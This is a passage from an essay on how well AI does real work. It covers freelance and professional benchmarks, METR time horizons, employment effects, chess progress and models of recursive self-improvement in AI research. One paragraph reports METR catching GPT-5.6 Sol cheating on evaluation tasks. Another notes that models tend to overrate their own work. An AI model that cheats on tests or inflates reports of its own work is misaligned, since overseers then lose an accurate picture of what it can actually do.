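if we ignore the small price of the model itself. This is a saving of about 61 per cent. Most of the remaining cost is the expert who checks the work, so further improvements in the model would save little unless they also made checking quicker or unnecessary.

Skipping the check is risky. Experts who reviewed tasks that GPT-5 lost rated about 3 per cent of its failures as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of the comparisons, so about one task in 55 had a catastrophic result. GPT-5 is an old model and newer ones may do much better, but the cost estimates don't include such mistakes.

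### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the test with the much lower score. It contains 240 past projects, some bought from freelancers on the website Upwork and others collected from elsewhere online. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the product that the professional delivered. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. Another wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

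The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the brief and the professional's work. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers also tried detailed checklists, but these left out too much, because a design can meet every item on a list and still look amateurish. At first the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

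By February 2026 the best result was still only about 4 per cent. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5's result as 16.1 per cent, a negligible difference. A score of 15.8 per cent is 38 of the 240 projects, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 21 per cent, all of it far above the first result.

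Only part of the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent comes from better models. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use. The new ones had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. Because the models tended to overrate their own work, a separate AI critic also reviewed each product and sent it back for changes. Employers can use such a setup too, so the increase is legitimate, but it measures progress in whole systems rather than in models alone.

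At this success rate, few clients would save money by trying the AI first. If AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, an attempt saves on average

0.158 × 633 ≈ $100

and the attempt and the checking together have to cost less than that. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. It didn't always spend the whole budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to work out which 16 per cent of the results were good.

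AI cannot yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to pass older models' work at the same overall rate as human evaluators. It then passed far too much of the new models' work, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.3 per cent. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture but delivered a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Noticing the mismatch requires opening the 3D model in software and looking around, which AI systems are bad at. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so AI judges may be good enough to show which of two models is better, but not how close either is to a professional.

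### How long a task can AI complete?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, uses a suite of software tasks to measure a model's "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

To estimate the horizon, researchers give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

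p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Two months later, a correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At that rate of doubling, a 20 per cent reduction is equivalent to about a month of progress.

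The more important problem is that the tasks are becoming too short to test the models' limits. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so researchers need plenty of tasks that are long enough for it to fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only report "at least 16 hours", and it warned in May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

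In June, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Counting a correct answer obtained by cheating as a success gives a longer horizon than counting it as a failure. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

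Because the horizon is measured at 50 per cent reliability, it overstates how useful a model would be to many employers. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is three hours. In the earlier example of a worker whose undetected failures cost $1,000, the machine had to succeed 95.4 per cent of the time. This model would reach that rate only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. At 99 per cent, the limit would be about seven minutes.

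### Why do the results differ so much?

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that Mercor produced. The best scores in February 2026 were very different:

| Test | Average human time | Information supplied | How graders decide | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% |
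| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | An AI checks it against a list of required facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | People judge whether a client would accept it | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain the order, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but not the highest scores. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, they succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, so the Center for AI Safety decided that a time horizon would make no sense there. Some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, was still beyond the models, while they could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's horizons may summarize progress in software well, but we can't use them to predict which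 freelance projects AI can do.

In GDPval, satisfying a client seems to be easier than winning a comparison with a professional's work, so the scoring rule probably does not explain why results are lower on the Remote Labor Index. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Only about 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of the comparisons, so roughly 18 per cent of its work was unusable. A client who only wanted something usable might have accepted the other 82 per cent, which is more than twice GPT-5's score of 39 per cent. Scoring GDPval on whether the work was usable would therefore raise its results and increase the difference from the Remote Labor Index.

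The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the products by looking at or listening to them. These projects require good visual judgement and the use of specialised software, and AI is weaker at both.

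GDPval also gives the model exact instructions and the right files, whereas a worker often has to find out what the boss wants and where the information is. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. APEX-Agents tests a related skill by hiding the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects, but its scores are low partly because its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

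Agents' Last Exam, a newer test, consists of long professional workflows from 55 sub-industries, with outcomes that graders can verify. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* includes several models from the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent of the 122 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 per cent, a difference of four tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's score was much higher than its pass rate, at 77.4 per cent, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. Partly finishing every task may be much less useful to an employer than fully finishing most of them.

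An average can hide the same difference in any of these tests. A model that scores 50 per cent might always do half of the tasks perfectly and always fail the rest, so an employer could give it the first half and keep people for the others. Or it might have an even chance of success on every task, and then somebody would have to check all of its work. GDPval's results partly fit the first case. By October 2025 the best models were close to the professionals in retail, wholesale and government, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

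### Work that nobody tests

All these tests concern work that people can do alone at a computer. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or knowledge that workers rarely write down. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require conversations with the client and work whose results take time to appear, such as making a website easier to find through search engines. These are significant parts of working life. A lawyer, for example, may need several meetings to find out what a client is worried about before spending an afternoon writing the contract.

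Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, about a sixth of the $18 trillion that Mechanize estimates all American workers earn. The tasks cover only part of what those workers do. The results may well apply to similar office jobs that GDPval doesn't include, but they are very weak evidence of how well AI could do the work of nurses or electricians.

In a benchmark map from October 2026, the company Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in the US occupational database. It found that the benchmarks adequately covered at least one task in only 208 occupations, or 23 per cent. They provide almost no direct evidence about whether AI can do the work of the other 715.

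Mercor has a commercial reason to emphasise these gaps. According to its *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, experts on its platform receive over $4 million a day to train leading AI models, and the company also sells evaluations, so every untested occupation is a possible sale. But other researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a study that matched examples from agent benchmarks to the activities and skills in American jobs. The benchmarks mostly tested software engineering, and their focus was quite different from how employment is distributed across the economy.

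Physical work is the largest omission. An AI might do some of it without a robot, by instructing a person. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote in August 2026 that guiding someone with little training through repairing a broken factory machine did not seem within reach yet, although it would presumably be very valuable. He doesn't expect ordinary benchmarks to measure the messiest kinds of work, and prefers case studies such as Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A café can fail because of a late delivery or a rude customer, which a benchmark made of files can't reproduce. But one café is a very small sample, and its success or failure could be due to its location.

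### Have employers started to replace people?

If AI could do most office work cheaply, we would expect to see some sign of it in the economy. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures in which the share of American firms that said they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same survey question. That is fast growth, but almost four in five firms still said they didn't use it.

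These figures are hard to compare with the test results because a firm that uses AI to write one advertisement counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department. Epoch AI's polling suggests light use is more typical, since people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

Adoption figures are better evidence of what AI has changed so far than of what it can do, so low adoption doesn't show that the tests exaggerate AI's abilities. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that inventions such as electricity often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments their rules. The best models of 2026 are also only months old.

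Employment figures could reveal that AI is replacing workers even when firms don't report it. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI had displaced workers on a large scale.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose young people make up 10 per cent of an occupation. If their employment falls by 19 per cent and nobody else's changes, total employment falls by only 1.9 per cent, which could easily be hidden by normal fluctuations in the labour market. Employers can also leave junior posts empty without dismissing anyone, which is roughly what businesses told Anthropic's interviewers they were doing.

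It is less clear that AI is the cause. Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, and a fall in hiring at software companies, for example, would affect young programmers whether or not AI could do their work. GDPval compares models with professionals who have 14 years of experience, and the models often win. If AI is responsible, we might therefore expect experienced workers to be affected too, yet the least experienced seem to be faring worst. This may be because junior staff often do self-contained, clearly specified tasks like those in GDPval, while senior staff decide what needs doing and check the results.

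### What share of human work can AI do?

None of these tests measures what Nilsson wanted to know, which is the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. They score tasks or projects from a minority of occupations, but a job also includes the bottleneck tasks that connect one piece of work to the next. Brand and Burnham think even perfect scores would not mean AI could replace the professionals. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

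For office tasks that come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, the best models now produce work that experts usually like at least as much as a professional's. The 85 per cent figure is probably too high for tasks the developers haven't seen, but the five models listed for Mercor's extended set scored between 58 and 65 per cent. The figure is a little under half for long workflows, and it was about one in six in July for freelance projects with a lot of design work. The freelance figure may already be out of date, because it comes from Fable 5 and rose almost fourfold between February and July.

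Averaging these numbers into one estimate for the whole economy would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how many office tasks, freelance designs and long workflows it included, and would leave out everything that nobody has tested. Suppose that AI could completely replace people in all 208 occupations for which Mercor found any adequate coverage. If every occupation counted equally, the share that AI could take over might be anywhere from 23 to 100 per cent, depending on the other 715. Today's models probably can't replace most people who work with their hands, but that is a judgement about robots and physical skill, and these tests provide no evidence for it.

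## Does anything important happen when AI reaches human level?

Computers overtook the best human chess players about twenty years ago, and AI has since overtaken people at other tasks, so we can check whether anything changed when it did. Progress might slow at human level because machines have nobody better to learn from, or speed up because they start to improve themselves. Progress might also continue as before while AI's effects on the world change abruptly.

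### How quickly does AI pass through the human range?

People who think human level is an arbitrary point often say that AI passes it without slowing down. Some also say that AI goes from the level of the weakest people to that of the strongest in almost no time, as in the forecast that it will match the average person one day and Einstein the next. Results from games support the first claim but not the second.

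AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when a player loses. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. A 1957 program was rated about 800, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, so computers took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any person. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it should have been rated higher than him.

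Between 2006 and 2020, the rating of the best chess program rose by 656 points to 3,558. That is about 47 points a year, compared with about 43 a year between 1957 and 2006. Chess programs therefore improved about as fast after passing the human range as they had while crossing it. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts could not find a reliable source for the early ratings, but it shows no sign of a plateau at human level.

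AI also took decades to cross the human range in other games. It took about 38 years in draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and more than 30 in Go (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Progress in draughts stopped in 2007, when a program achieved perfect play, 13 years after computers overtook people. The rules of draughts set that limit, regardless of how well people play.

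Progress in image recognition was much faster. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

How fast progress appears also depends on when one starts watching. Slate Star Codex notes that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to being the overwhelming world champion in six months. Anyone who started paying attention just before then would have seen a sudden leap and missed the decades when programs slowly overtook amateurs. For many tasks, nobody can reconstruct this kind of earlier progress because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, developers tested their systems only against experts.

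Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, expects general AI to take some time to pass through the human range as well. If many narrow skills each pass through it gradually, and at different times, overall performance should also change gradually. One reader objected that the range in chess reflects training as well as talent, since champions have studied for years and beginners have not. The 49 years may therefore reflect how much practice matters in chess, and the range of general intelligence may still be quite narrow.

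Grace herself gives a reason why general AI might improve faster than chess programs, which gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. She estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. Brain size varies between people by about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so doubling it would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations. But no healthy person has a brain twice the normal size, so the calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the data.

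### Faster passages since 2024

Recent tests have gone from very hard to nearly solved within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now saturated within months.

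FrontierMath, a set of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days, is a more striking case. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that the best score rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent during 2025. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The model then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

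The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43 in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but not by much. Even if every correct answer to 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to only about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

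Tier 4 does not show how long AI takes to cross the human range, though, because almost everyone would score zero on it. A test that covers only the very top of the range can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while ability rises steadily. For example, under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that scores 5 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.4 needs to gain only 17 points on the index to score 98 per cent. The rise on FrontierMath is good evidence that AI didn't stall at the level of expert problem-solvers, but much weaker evidence that it moved quickly from the level of an average person to Einstein's.

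### Could there be a plateau near human level?

Training a language model to predict human text doesn't strictly limit it to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, an author can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factorise the product, which is far harder than multiplying them. However, a model may not learn skills this hard from prediction alone.

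Developers also no longer rely only on imitation. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. If a computer can check the answer, no human needs to be able to find it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and in 2017 it was rated just below 3,500, far beyond human level.

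A plateau is more plausible for work that only people can judge. A program can check a proof but not whether a novel is moving. If a model is rewarded according to readers' ratings, it may stop improving once readers can no longer tell that its writing is getting better.

The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests another possible limit, though its author admits this is speculation. The human brain may already be close to the best that any method of thinking can do with a given amount of data and computation. Much of our advantage over other animals may come from language. If so, it was a one-off gain that AI can't repeat, and our achievements are weaker evidence that much better minds are possible.

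Readers raise two objections. First, AI can pass on knowledge better than people can, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, while a student needs years to learn what an expert knows. Second, people seem to be far from the best possible at AI research. One commenter gives the example of ReLU, a very simple function now common in neural networks. A paper in Nature explained one of its advantages in 2000, but researchers rediscovered it only around 2010. The author replies that a nearly perfect AI might also overlook ideas that seem obvious afterwards, because nobody can search through everything.

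The author still expects AI to end up with far more power than people, because it can run faster and in many copies. But its growth would then depend on chips, memory and data, which people could control more easily than an AI that kept finding better ways to think.

### The level that matters for self-improvement

The most dramatic thing that might happen at human level is the intelligence explosion I. J. Good argued for, but his argument depends on only one human skill, designing machines. An AI that matched the average person at everything would not set off the explosion, because the average person can't improve an AI model. But if an AI were as good at AI research as the best researchers, it might set off the explosion even if it couldn't write a decent poem or cook a meal. The relevant comparison is therefore with AI researchers, who are a tiny and unusual part of humanity.

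Even for them, parity is not an exact threshold. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, so AI that is slightly worse than a good researcher but much cheaper could do more research in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes cost in its definition. It defines AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, without help and at equal cost.

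Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one attempt to measure how close this is. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. The work that Claude leads is at AL4, and Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

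Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. If the models overrated AI's contribution, the result would be too high, and outsiders can't check the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share would be harder to inflate because it comes from financial accounts instead of a model's ratings.

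A share of the work is also not a measure of speed. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people and Claude do together.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Good wrote that once a machine could design even better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not follow. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to train an equally capable model. In simplified form,

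speed of improvement = k × A^ε

where k is a constant and ε describes how strongly existing progress affects further progress. It combines two effects. Better algorithms may make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If ε is 1.5, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total, which is literally an explosion. If ε is 0.5, the next doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is improving itself. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, the outcome depends on whether ε is above or below 1.

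To estimate which side of 1 we are on, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and the effort that goes into research have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. They also estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Acceleration then sustains itself if

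1 × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. It has to be at least 0.15, or 15 per cent.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

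Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times, which would be less than 3 per cent per point. Faster staff also speed up only part of research, because much of it depends on running experiments on scarce computer chips.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level, and the last four raised it to 4 times. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 28 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

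Such an acceleration could also be temporary. If two parts of training each account for half the cost, and AI nearly eliminates the cost of one, efficiency only doubles, and further progress has to come from the other part. AI might also get better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as quickly at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

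### Acceleration before parity

Newer evidence suggests that AI research has already sped up a good deal while people still direct it. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which by itself would have made improvement about 1.7 times as fast.

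Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So progress nearly doubled in speed before AI matched the researchers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR estimates a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. It gave very little weight to polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times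 as fast.

This does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues. A laboratory that doubles its speed once and then stays at the new pace has accelerated, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. For that, the laboratory would have to keep getting faster without more chips or staff.

Parity could still matter because AI research may have a bottleneck like the last task in the ten-task job. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If people must still do a tenth of the research, it can speed up at most tenfold. Once AI can do that tenth acceptably, only chips, data and the difficulty of the problems limit the speed-up. That would be a real change at roughly human level, but only for the last few tasks in one profession, and a tenfold speed-up would already have transformed the field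 by then.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that its argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### A few superhuman skills can be enough

The same reasoning applies to other effects of AI. Whether a machine has a particular human skill matters only if the effect depends on that skill, and a machine can often make up for a weakness with a strength. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition than their opponents, but they could search through far more moves. Years after Go programs had overtaken the best professionals, an amateur beat one of the programs by exploiting a blind spot that a strong human player would not have. The program still played at a superhuman level against anyone who didn't know the trick.

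Research may allow similar substitutions. Suppose a scientist tests 20 ideas a year and four of them work. An AI with worse judgement, whose ideas work only one time in a hundred, would still have ten successes if it could test 1,000 in the same year. Whether this is practical depends on how long each test takes, because the AI needs a hundred tests for each success and the scientist needs five. Poor judgement would matter little in searching for faster code, which takes seconds to test, but a lot in designing a new kind of model that takes months to train.

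Dangerous abilities can also arrive long before general ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The framework sorts models by the severity of the harm their abilities could make possible, not by whether they match people in general. Astra does not seem to match people in general. It failed more than half of the long workflows in Agents' Last Exam, and it would be no use as a nurse or an electrician. OpenAI gives its full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Waiting for human-level AI before taking such precautions would have been too late. Schneider's warning about "savant" systems would lead us to expect dangerous abilities in a model that is limited elsewhere.

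### Defining thresholds by their effects

Some researchers therefore prefer to define advanced AI by its effects on the world. The best-known such term is "transformative AI", which usually means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could only discover new materials and medicines might be transformative without being able to hold a conversation, while human-level AI might not transform the economy if it cost too much to run.

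This definition avoids the problem of how to weight an AI's uneven abilities, but it makes the threshold depend on much more than the AI. The same model might transform a country that let companies use it freely but change little in one that banned it. People may also recognise the threshold only after AI has passed it, as they did with the industrial revolution. In that case, the definition wouldn't help a government decide whether a company may release a model next month.

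AI companies try to solve this by setting thresholds for what a model could bring about, which they can test before release. But these can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read METR's report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.3 to 3 times, so two people could accept the same definition and data and still disagree about whether she is right.
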